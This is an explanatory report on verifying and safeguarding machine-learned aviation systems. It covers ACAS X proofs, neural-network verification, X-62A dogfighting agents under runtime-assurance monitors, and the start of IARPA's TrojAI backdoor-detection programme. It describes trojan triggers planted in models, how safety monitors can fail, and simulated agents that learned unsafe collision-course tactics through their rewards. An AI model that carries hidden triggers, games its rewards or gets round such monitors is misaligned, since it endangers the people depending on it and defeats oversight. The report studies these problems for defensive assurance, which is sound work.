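Flight tests alone could not measure the safety of such a system, because mid-air collisions are too rare. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet transport aircraft at about one per 100 million flight hours. Testers would therefore have to fly a new system for about 300 million hours without a collision to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher.

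Lincoln therefore relied on encounter models, statistical descriptions of how aircraft move when they come near each other. Engineers fit a model to radar tracks and use it to generate random encounters. They then simulate the sensors, alerts and pilots' responses to see how each encounter ends. Every run begins with two aircraft already close together, so no computing time is spent on empty sky. Such models date from the 1980s, but early ones drew on small samples, of 1,683 encounters in one case and 2,387 in another. Lincoln's own model appears to be based on 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites, according to a chart in Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008).

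The team tested ACAS X on encounters from this model and on replayed radar tracks of more than 100,000 real encounters that had set off TCAS. Other simulations added blunders by pilots and controllers to specific procedures, such as landing on parallel runways. A final set contained unlikely but very difficult encounters that engineers had previously used to stress TCAS. After each round, experts looked at the results, asked for changes and ran the tests again, for six rounds in all.

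The main measure of safety was the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.05 means that five near collisions would happen with the system for every hundred without it.

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.0896 | 0.0480 |
| Alerts when aircraft intend to pass 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
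| Alerts when aircraft intend to pass 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Alerts on parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 |

ACAS X was safer and also raised about 40% fewer alerts overall. That is a better result than a simple trade-off would allow, since a designer can always buy safety by alerting more. (The article gives the reduction in collision risk as 47% in one place and 54% in another. The two risk ratios support the lower figure.)

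Parallel approaches are the exception and show the weakness of the method. ACAS X raised over a third more alerts than TCAS on these approaches because its designers had not explicitly included them in the model used to compute the table. Aircraft landing side by side are close together on purpose, but the table treated them like any other pair on nearby paths. Testers found this problem only because they had a separate set of parallel approaches to test.

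Other gaps of this kind could be harder to find. Lincoln developed both the logic and the encounter model, so a mistaken belief about how pilots react could easily be in both. The recorded encounters are a useful check because they come from real flights, but they include only those in which TCAS raised an alert, so they would omit dangers that TCAS failed to detect. More simulation does not solve this problem, because any error in the simulator also affects the billions of virtual flight hours that MGHPCC reports for ACAS X.

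The FAA planned the first flight test for 2013. A TCAS manufacturer was to put the new logic into its existing unit and leave the sensors unchanged, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the logic. Aircraft from the FAA's technical centre in Atlantic City would then fly planned encounters, some of them genuine conflicts and some normal procedures in which the system should not issue alerts. A test like this can show that the software runs on real hardware and that crews find the alerts acceptable, but it includes far too few encounters to measure the risk of collision.

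### Proofs about the table

A simulation covers only the encounters that someone runs. A group from Carnegie Mellon and APL wanted a guarantee for every encounter of a certain kind. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) deals with the version for large aircraft, which gives only vertical advice.

They could not prove the table safe directly. The system interpolates between the table's entries, which creates more than 29 million interpolation regions, too many for their proof methods. So they began without the table and asked, for each piece of advice, in which positions of the other aircraft following the advice would be certain to prevent a near collision.

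Consider the advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A pilot who obeys it as weakly as the rules allow will accelerate upwards at a quarter of g until the aircraft reaches that rate, and will then hold it. Every other way of obeying takes the aircraft higher. An intruder that is safely below the weakest climb is therefore safely below all of them. In the simplest case, where the aircraft meet head-on and the pilot responds at once, the condition is that at every future time t

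|r − r_v t| > 500 ft or h < h_n(t) − 100 ft.

Here r is the horizontal distance at the start, r_v is the closing speed, h is the intruder's initial height above the aircraft, and h_n(t) is how far the aircraft has risen relative to the intruder by time t in the weakest permitted climb. The team used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no near collision can occur as long as all the advice meets this condition. They then extended the proof to pilots who respond slowly, to encounters at an angle, and to advice that is safe only if the system corrects it later.

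The proofs assume that both aircraft fly straight, as seen from above, at constant speed, that the intruder holds a steady rate of climb or descent, and that the pilot complies within a stated time. These assumptions weaken the guarantee.

Next they compared the proved regions with version 13 of the table, which stores scores for 648 billion combinations of conditions. Checking them all took about eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each. They counted a counterexample whenever the table's advice failed the safety condition but other advice would have met it. For advice that had to be safe without later correction, they checked about 196 billion states and found around 15 billion counterexamples, or roughly 8%.

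Most of that count probably reflects a deliberate design choice. To avoid disturbing pilots needlessly, ACAS X often begins with mild advice, or none, and strengthens it only if the danger persists. The condition is also stricter than safety requires, so some advice fails it without leading to a collision. When the team allowed for later corrections, the count fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on what they assumed about the pilot. The highest figure is about 0.14% of all the states in the table.

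Some of the remaining cases were real faults. In one from the first comparison, the two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so one will pass over the other in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. If neither changes course, they pass through the same altitude after about ten seconds, while still almost 2,000 feet apart, and the intruder ends up 560 feet below. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off immediately, the aircraft gains only about 68 more feet while the intruder descends 500 feet in the 20 seconds. The intruder is then 32 feet above, well inside the limit for a near collision, so the advice creates the danger unless the system changes it in time.

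The ACAS X developers had already found this behaviour by simulation and were correcting it in a later version. It is encouraging that two such different methods agreed, though the proof was not essential for finding this fault. The proof was probably more valuable for identifying cases that later advice cannot repair. In one of them, both aircraft are descending, 300 feet apart in altitude, and the advice in the table is to keep descending. The strongest descent available is only slightly faster than the current one, so no later order to descend can separate the aircraft soon enough, whereas an early order to climb would have worked. The team passed encounters like this to the developers as test cases.

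Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because they checked only the table's entries, not the values interpolated between them. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) extended the proofs in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* by treating an encounter as a game between players.

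### Forty-five neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to do nothing. Its table of scores was large, so researchers proposed replacing it with neural networks that would give nearly the same scores in about a thousandth of the space. An early prototype used 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Each network took five numbers describing the encounter and scored each of the five possible actions.

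Checking the table does not verify the networks, because they only approximate it. A network also has no entries for analysts to check one by one. It accepts any combination of real numbers within its range, so the number of possible inputs is infinite.

The networks are made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Everything else in the network is linear, and mathematicians have had efficient ways of solving systems of linear constraints since the 1940s. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the difficulty of verification to the ReLUs. If a solver considers both possibilities for every unit, the number of cases doubles with each one. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations.

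In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues, including Mykel Kochenderfer, the first author of Lincoln's account of ACAS X, published a way to avoid most of that work. The Reluplex solver proves that a network never does something by searching for an input that makes the network do it and finding none. It solves the linear constraints first and, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes, temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if the repairs fail.

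A simple example is a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose outputs are added. The claim is that the sum never reaches 1.5. The solver looks for a case where it does, and might begin with x = 1 and unit outputs of 1 and 0.5. These add up to 1.5, but the second unit should give 0 when x is 1, and correcting it lowers the sum to 1. After a few failed repairs, the solver splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second unit gives 0 and the first at most 1. If x is negative, the first gives 0 and the second at most 1. The sum can't reach 1.5 in either case, so the claim is true for every x in the range, including values that tests would not try.

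*DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true, and complete, meaning that with enough time it will settle any question of this type. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of the ACAS Xu prototype, whose networks were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could handle. One property was that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving closer, the network will order a turn.

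Their ten properties became a standard test for later tools. Researchers now check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. At the 2026 annual competition for verification tools, three tools completed all 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. A failure means that at least one input in the region gives a forbidden output, but it does not show whether that output would endanger an aircraft.

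### Why single outputs did not settle safety

Each of these proofs covers one run of one network, but a collision-avoidance system runs every second, and each piece of advice changes the situation the system faces next. A network could satisfy the property about an intruder straight ahead by ordering a left turn, then a right turn a second later, then another left. Every output would be a turn, as the property requires, but the aircraft would still fly almost straight into the intruder.

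Engineers call a property of a single network output open-loop. A closed-loop property, such as "no collision", covers the network and the moving aircraft together over time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to check the no-collision property for the 45 networks.

The researchers worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collisions into small cells according to position, speed and heading, and for each cell calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier states, with the inputs rounded to a grid, to see whether the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision. If so, they went back another second. A chain that reaches back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, is a complete path from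 a safe start to a collision, while a chain that ends before that distance is harmless.

Rounding makes the number of network runs finite. The method only needs to run the networks, so their size and internal structure hardly matter. However, a path that ends in a collision could be an effect of the rounding, so Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found paths that also ended in collisions in the original, unrounded system.

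The analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. These conditions favour the system, which greatly strengthens the finding that it can fail, because a real system has to cope with late responses and with intruders that turn. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, the analysis proved the rounded version of the system safe.

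The finding concerns an early prototype and does not establish that later versions of ACAS Xu have the same fault. It is also unclear from the collisions alone whether the compression introduced the fault or the original table already had it. But in five years of proofs about these same networks, nobody had proved the most important property, that they prevent collisions. Where engineers cannot prove this, runtime assurance is one alternative.

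### How large a network verifiers can handle

Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, called parameters. Researchers have since applied verification tools to much larger networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. Thirteen tools competed in 2026. The best tools in both years calculated upper and lower limits on each unit's value, layer by layer, for a whole region of inputs at once. If the limits on the network's output are too loose to settle the question, the tool divides the problem and tries again on the parts. Graphics processors can do many of these calculations in parallel.

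The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties it was given, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel and some to all 150,528 input values. On image classifiers with only 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tools settled 80% of the questions in one set and 89% in another. The comparison is not a fair one, because the organisers of those sets had removed the easy questions, but it does show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The structure of the network, the size of the input region and the way the network was trained matter at least as much. In a set of 60 hard questions about networks trained to be provably robust, the best tool settled 38.

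The properties also differ in usefulness. An ACAS Xu property covers a wide range of encounters and describes behaviour that matters to a pilot. A typical image property is that small changes to the pixels of one picture will not change its label. Nobody can write a general specification of a lorry in pixels, so this is about as much as a verifier can prove, and it gives no assurance about a different photograph. Networks that deal with physical quantities are better suited to verification. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos contributed a set of problems in which a network predicts settings for a power grid and the verifier checks whether they stay close enough to the grid's physical limits. The best tool settled over 98% of these problems.

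A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the main part of the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and the winner gave one. On a set of 200 properties of small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200, while the next best tool proved 123. The set contains almost no properties known to be false, so a tool that wrongly declared everything proved would also get full marks. ACT may have a better method, but it gave ten wrong answers on other sets. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

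Verification of closed-loop safety has also progressed, though on a smaller scale. One of the 2026 sets covers simple control tasks, with the controller and the physics of the machine combined into a single network. The verifier must determine whether a system that starts anywhere in a safe region will stay there. Three tools settled all 12 questions, and the property held in six. The networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and describe machines with at most six state variables.

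## X-62A: flying machine-learned pilots in a test jet

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which began in 2019, trained AI agents (programs that choose an aircraft's manoeuvres) in simulation, and by the end of 2022 they were flying a modified F-16. Nobody had proved the agents safe, because two fighters turning hard around each other are far too complicated for today's closed-loop proofs. The engineers instead surrounded the agents with protections that were meant to work however badly an agent flew.

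### What won in the simulator

The programme opened with the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, in which agents flew simulated F-16s. DARPA wanted to find out whether agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain that it hired the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) to create the arena. According to APL's web page on the contest, also titled *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the laboratory also wrote the computer-flown opponents, which grew more capable as the agents trained against them. In the final that August, an agent from Heron Systems, a defence contractor in Maryland, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Five wins without a loss show, with 95% confidence, only that the agent had at least about a 55% chance of winning each round against that pilot in that simulator.

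The agent's tactics mattered more for later work than its win. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), it spent three days "playing chicken" with computer-flown jets before it met the human. Flying straight at an opponent for a shot can work in a simulator, where a collision destroys nothing. Air Force training rules forbid it in practice fights because they put safe separation ahead of winning. The early simulations also left out the jet's structural limits. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said they had no rules on how "not to break the airplane", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

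Both habits came from the agents' training rather than from a malfunction. The agents learned by flying billions of simulated engagements and receiving rewards for what worked, so they did not learn to stay within limits that the simulation omitted or penalised too lightly. The designers of ACAS X had made the same kind of omission with parallel approaches. The ACE team added the structural limits before any agent flew a real aircraft.

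### Who paid, built and tested

DARPA paid for the AI agents. According to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), APL and the companies EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI supplied the agents for the first flights. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says it contributed several million dollars to the aircraft's conversion. A Lockheed Martin module sends the agent data on what the aircraft is doing and turns the agent's commands into movements of the controls. The US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California ran the flights, and its students played a large part in designing the tests.

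APL had built the arena in 2020 and was now also supplying an agent. This dual role would be a conflict of interest in a competition for a contract, but it probably did little harm here because the school ran the tests and nobody was choosing an aircraft to buy. The announcements by DARPA and the Air Force list many partners but not the office that approved the flights. The Pentagon's separate policy on autonomous weapons would apply to any decision to field such an agent in a weapon.

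The first flights took place over several days in December 2022. DARPA had planned to try the agents on smaller aircraft first but dropped that step, which saved a year or more. A crash would have cost less with a small aircraft, so skipping the step was reasonable only if the X-62A could protect itself and its crew from an agent's mistakes. Hefron reported no major problems in the flights, though the agents behaved somewhat differently than they had in simulation.

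### Protection in layers

The team began testing in simulation and, according to Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, moved to live flight only when simulated flights were routinely safe.

Engineers then had to install the agent on the aircraft and test it on the ground, which took three months for one set of flights in 2026. During ACE, this could be much faster. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers updated the flight-control software overnight and flew it the next morning, and sometimes loaded an agent from a laptop beside the aircraft or even after take-off. Overnight checks can cover only a small part of what new software might do, so much of the safety had to come from other measures.

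Much of the tests' safety came from a system much older than the agents. The X-62A monitors more than 200 flight limits, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Engineers had proved this system in the late 1990s, and the ACE team did not change it. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that every test counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than an ordinary F-16 flight.

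Because a jet flying well within its own limits can still hit another aircraft, the team also encoded rules for avoiding the ground and other aircraft. It added combat training rules, the zones in which a weapon may be used and the need for a clear line of fire. These rules directly addressed the behaviour seen in 2020, but they worked at least partly through the agent's training, so they were less independent of the agent than the safety trips were.

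The people on board were another layer. Two pilots sat in the X-62A, and they could disconnect the agent at any time.

The school approached the most dangerous manoeuvres gradually. The X-62A first flew defensively, then offensively, and finally in nose-to-nose engagements in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, gives the speed as 1,200 miles per hour, presumably the combined speed of the two jets. At that rate they would cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who became concerned only at that distance would have very little time to act, so the crew depended heavily on how the team had planned the encounter and on what it had already seen at greater distances.

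### What the dogfights measured

The X-62A flew the dogfights against an ordinary F-16 flown by a human, over a couple of weeks in September 2023. The safety pilots never used the switch that disconnects the agent, and DARPA says the agents broke none of the training rules. Hefron said the pilots hadn't had to take control in the earlier flights either.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights began, but Kohler appears to give 21 as the total. Over those 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

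The software kept changing and the pilots switched between several agents, so the 21 flights are better understood as short tests of many versions than as repeated trials of one. None of the flights had a takeover. Even if the software had stayed the same, that result would support only the claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 87% of such flights need no takeover, which is weak for an aircraft with people in it.

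The unused switch is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the automatic safety trips act without the pilot. An agent could have repeatedly run into a limit without anyone touching the switch. The announcements don't include a count of these trips. DARPA and the Air Force published no failure rate, and they classified the outcomes of the fights, including the win-loss ratio.

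Hefron said that asking who won does not capture everything the tests achieved. That is fair, since the main purpose was to show that a learned agent could fly a real fighter within the rules. But an agent can stay within the rules by flying cautiously. Without the results, outsiders can't tell how much the safety rules reduced an agent's fighting ability, or whether an agent that obeyed them would still be worth having.

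ACE also tried to measure how far pilots trusted the agents. At the University of Iowa, Air Force test pilots flew in L-29 training jets and managed the wider battle while an agent handled the dogfight. Cockpit sensors recorded the pilots' physical responses, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots were relying on the agent or watching it anxiously. The experiment measured trust but not whether that trust was justified, which is the harder part of the problem that the Software Engineering Institute's CaTE centre works on.

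In May 2024, after weeks of preparatory tests, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A under an agent's control. The flight was a strong public sign of confidence, but one more safe flight adds almost no statistical evidence of reliability. Valpiani had pointed to a more lasting obstacle the month before. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reported him as saying that aircraft controlled by machine learning had no route to flight certification. One proposed route is to certify the protections instead of the agent.

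### How runtime assurance works

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which had been on these jets for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

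*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with this rescue. The lead author, Kerianne Hobbs, works at AFRL. The tutorial explains why a system designed for human pilots is a good model for AI. An unconscious student and an unproven agent present engineers with the same problem, because nobody can guarantee that either one's next command will be safe.

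In runtime assurance, a primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, flies the aircraft while a monitor checks the aircraft's state and the commands it receives. A backup controller keeps a simple recovery manoeuvre ready. If the monitor detects that breaching a limit is about to become unavoidable, decision logic replaces the primary controller's command with the backup's. In the F-16's Auto GCAS, the backup always rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls 5 g.

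Only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them need thorough verification. They are much simpler than a dogfighting agent. They also do not change when developers retrain the agent, which is a large advantage in a programme where developers rewrite software overnight.

The monitor cannot simply wait until the aircraft reaches a limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the allowed states, which break no limit now, from the safe states, from which the vehicle can still avoid breaking one. Let φ(t, x) be the state that the aircraft reaches if it starts in state x and follows the backup manoeuvre for t seconds. Then x is safe if

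φ(t, x) is allowed for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) is in B,

where T is the length of the manoeuvre and B is a set of states in which the aircraft can remain indefinitely, such as a level circle at a safe height.

Before passing a command, the monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft by the next check and simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. If the simulated recovery succeeds, the monitor passes the command; otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while the aircraft can still recover. Provided that the monitor's predictions are right, the aircraft therefore always moves from one safe state to another, whether the primary controller is a person or a neural network and however bad its commands are.

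For example, an aircraft that must stay above 5,000 feet might be descending at 200 feet per second. The backup manoeuvre reduces the descent evenly to zero over 6 seconds, so the aircraft descends at an average of 100 feet per second and loses 600 feet. A recovery that starts at 5,600 feet therefore levels off at the 5,000-foot floor. But the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, and the aircraft falls 20 feet between checks. If the aircraft were at 5,610 feet at one check and the monitor waited, it would be at 5,590 feet by the next, too low to recover above the floor. The monitor must therefore start the recovery at any check where the aircraft is below 5,620 feet.

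More generally, the monitor must act by a height of

H + v² / 2a + vΔt,

where H is the floor, v the rate of descent, a the upward acceleration in the recovery and Δt the time between checks. In the example a is about 33 feet per second squared, or slightly more than 1 g on top of the 1 g of level flight. At twice the rate of descent, with the same pull, the height lost in the recovery quadruples to 2,400 feet, and the monitor must act by 7,440 feet.

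Runtime assurance offers limited protection because some rules, such as "attack only the right aircraft", are harder to write as conditions on the aircraft's state than "stay above 5,000 feet". An agent that constantly triggered the monitor would also be useless, even if the monitor kept it safe. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present runtime assurance as a way to add to engineers' confidence in the primary controller, and they warn against using it as a substitute for that confidence.

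### When the monitor is wrong

The guarantee depends on a model of the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft in the example responds more slowly than its model and takes 7 seconds to level out. It would lose 700 feet and end up 80 to 100 feet below the floor, even though the monitor worked as designed. An altimeter that reads 100 feet too high has the same effect, because the recovery starts 100 feet too low.

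A failed sensor can be worse than an inaccurate one. If the navigation unit is faulty, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks that its inputs are arriving and plausible, and it does not act if a part it depends on has failed. This is sensible when a conscious pilot is on board, because the pilot loses the protection but keeps control.

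The monitor can allow for small errors by taking over earlier, but it will then sometimes take over when nothing is wrong. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers concluded from their responses that a takeover would not annoy pilots if it came within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. In the worked example, the aircraft descends 300 feet in 1.5 seconds, so the recovery should begin no higher than 5,900 feet. That leaves the designer 280 feet, between 5,620 and 5,900, to allow for all errors in the sensors and the model.

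Needless takeovers matter because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead his colleagues to do so, leaving them without protection when they needed it. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The first two requirements mean, for instance, that Auto GCAS must not act during aerial refuelling or landing, and that the pilot must be able to interrupt it. A learned agent won't switch off its monitor, but false takeovers would still ruin missions and tempt the people in charge to loosen its limits.

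The X-62A has provided a public test of a gentler kind of monitor. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails, which they flew with the Test Pilot School in September 2024. Auto GCAS switches completely from the pilot to the backup. Guardrails mixes the two commands according to

u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command,

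and λ rises smoothly towards 1 as the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe states. If λ is 0.3, the pilot asks for 0.5 g and the backup asks for 2 g, the aircraft receives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.95 g. The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary without changing its height.

A human pilot, not an AI agent, flew these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. This is a demanding test for a monitor, though an agent might find combinations of commands that a person would not try. Over five flights and 14 test points, Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside a boundary on the map in every test of those limits.

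The paper reports a 100% success rate, but its measurements show some imperfections. When the pilot pulled hard, the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails had kept the command at or below 4 g, but the aircraft still exceeded the limit because the simplified model treated the response of the controls as a plain delay, while the real response overshot. Guardrails also began to intervene rather far above the floor. When the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft bobbed gently, because each correction moved it away from the limit and returned control to the pilot, who pushed down again.

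A stronger backup would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control, and a larger margin on the g limit would prevent the overshoot but stop the pilot using some of the jet's performance. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that develops such safety systems, so he has an interest in a favourable result. However, the paper describes these faults openly and in enough detail for other engineers to learn from them.

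### From the X-62A to aircraft without a cockpit

Until recently the agents on the X-62A fought using simulated target data. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School gave an agent real data from an infrared sensor pod. According to D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, agents carried out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) identifies the target as a live T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin made the agent and the sensor pod and helped integrate them with the aircraft, while the school conducted the flights. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center paid for the upgrade of the X-62A that prompted the tests.

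Real sensor data introduces distribution shift, because heat, haze and the background can differ from anything in the simulator. The 27 intercepts show that the whole chain from sensor to controls can work, but a success rate would also require the number of attempts and the range of conditions. According to *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a release carried by EIN Presswire, the school ran a parallel set of tests that month in which it installed an agent from an outside supplier and tried improved safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user.

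Limits of that kind will matter more in the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside piloted ones. Anduril's YFQ-44A began flight tests in October 2025 with semi-autonomous software (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). A year later, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical orders in flight, and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

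The software on these aircraft is interchangeable. In one flight, the YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's program to Anduril's own, according to Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests*. General Atomics has flown its rival aircraft, the YFQ-42A, for over four hours on software from Collins Aerospace, while an operator on the ground sent mission-level commands. If a monitor does not depend on how the primary controller works, the Air Force could change the supplier of the agent and keep the monitor.

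But the X-62A's safety trips hand the aircraft to a pilot in the cockpit, and these jets have none. A person on the ground or in another aircraft could lose contact or lack the time to understand what has gone wrong. The backup therefore has to keep the aircraft safe by itself, for example by flying to a safe place and circling there until someone sends new orders. It must also handle several limits at once. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, a modular system may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary as a result. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but Hobbs and colleagues note that integration adds greatly to cost and development time.

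Anduril and General Atomics received production contracts in June 2026, and the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in September the General Atomics jet was flying alongside crewed fighters but had not yet begun trials of actual teamwork. The Air Force plans to use data from the F-22 flight in further developmental testing. If those tests reveal faults in how the aircraft work with pilots, engineers will have to fix them while the factories are delivering jets.

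## TrojAI: testing detectors of hidden backdoors on withheld data

The Air Force can load different suppliers' software onto its uncrewed jets, but the buyer of a trained model usually knows little about how the supplier trained it. Someone may have planted a trojan, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *TrojAI*, IARPA's web page on its programme to address the problem, gives the example of a model that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by their clothing. A trojan could make it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Ordinary tests would probably miss this because the model would be right about everyone else. Even 299 trials without a failure would not show how the model responds to a trigger that none of them included.

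IARPA started TrojAI in 2020 to find out whether software could detect trojans in a finished model before anyone used it. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report and contains the results. The teams that built the detectors wrote the chapters on their own methods, and the test teams wrote a long analysis of how the detectors behaved.

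### Who built and who tested

IARPA paid for the work. The four main performers were the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the contractor Peraton and the research company SRI International. Their teams included universities such as Purdue, Indiana and the University of California San Diego. Four government-funded bodies did the testing: APL, the Software Engineering Institute, Sandia National Laboratories and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency.

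The testers made the models that the detectors had to examine, but they did not enter detectors of their own. This separated testing from development more cleanly than when APL tests its own robot. The testers still had a lot of influence, because they decided what counted as a trojan and how hard each test would be.

Nobody had to decide whether to put a detector into service. Kristopher Reese, who managed the programme, hoped that some organisation would become an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, a reference to the American company that certifies electrical products. He told SIGNAL Media, in *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, that this would help the government assess models that industry offers it.

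### How a round worked

The programme ran in rounds, each with its own kind of model. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists rounds from June 2020 to December 2024. They began with image classifiers, moved on to models that process text, find objects in pictures, detect malicious software or play simple games, and ended with large language models.

At the start of each round, the test team trained a set of models, about half of them with trojans. The trigger might be a coloured shape on a road sign, a tint over a whole picture or a phrase in a text. Across all rounds, the team produced 19,264 models, the largest with nine billion parameters.

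Clean models were hard to make because a badly trained classifier that keeps confusing two road signs looks much like one with a trojan. The testers therefore required high accuracy and tried to make the models resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an ordinary model. They had another 28,235 models left over, some below the accuracy standard and others surplus.

Next, the testers divided the models into three sets. They published the training set, with labels showing which models had trojans, so that performers could develop their detectors. They withheld the test set and a "holdout" set. In the first full round, the training set contained 1,000 models and the other two contained 100 each. Later training sets were smaller, and some had only one clean and one trojaned model, because a real buyer is unlikely to have a thousand labelled examples.

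A performer then packed its detector into a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs, and uploaded it to a shared folder. NIST's server checked the folder for new files about every ten minutes. It copied each container to a virtual machine, disconnected the machine from the network and ran the detector on the test models. Disconnecting the machine protected government computers from unfamiliar code and prevented the code from sending the test models out. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard, and a performer could submit again after roughly 12 hours.

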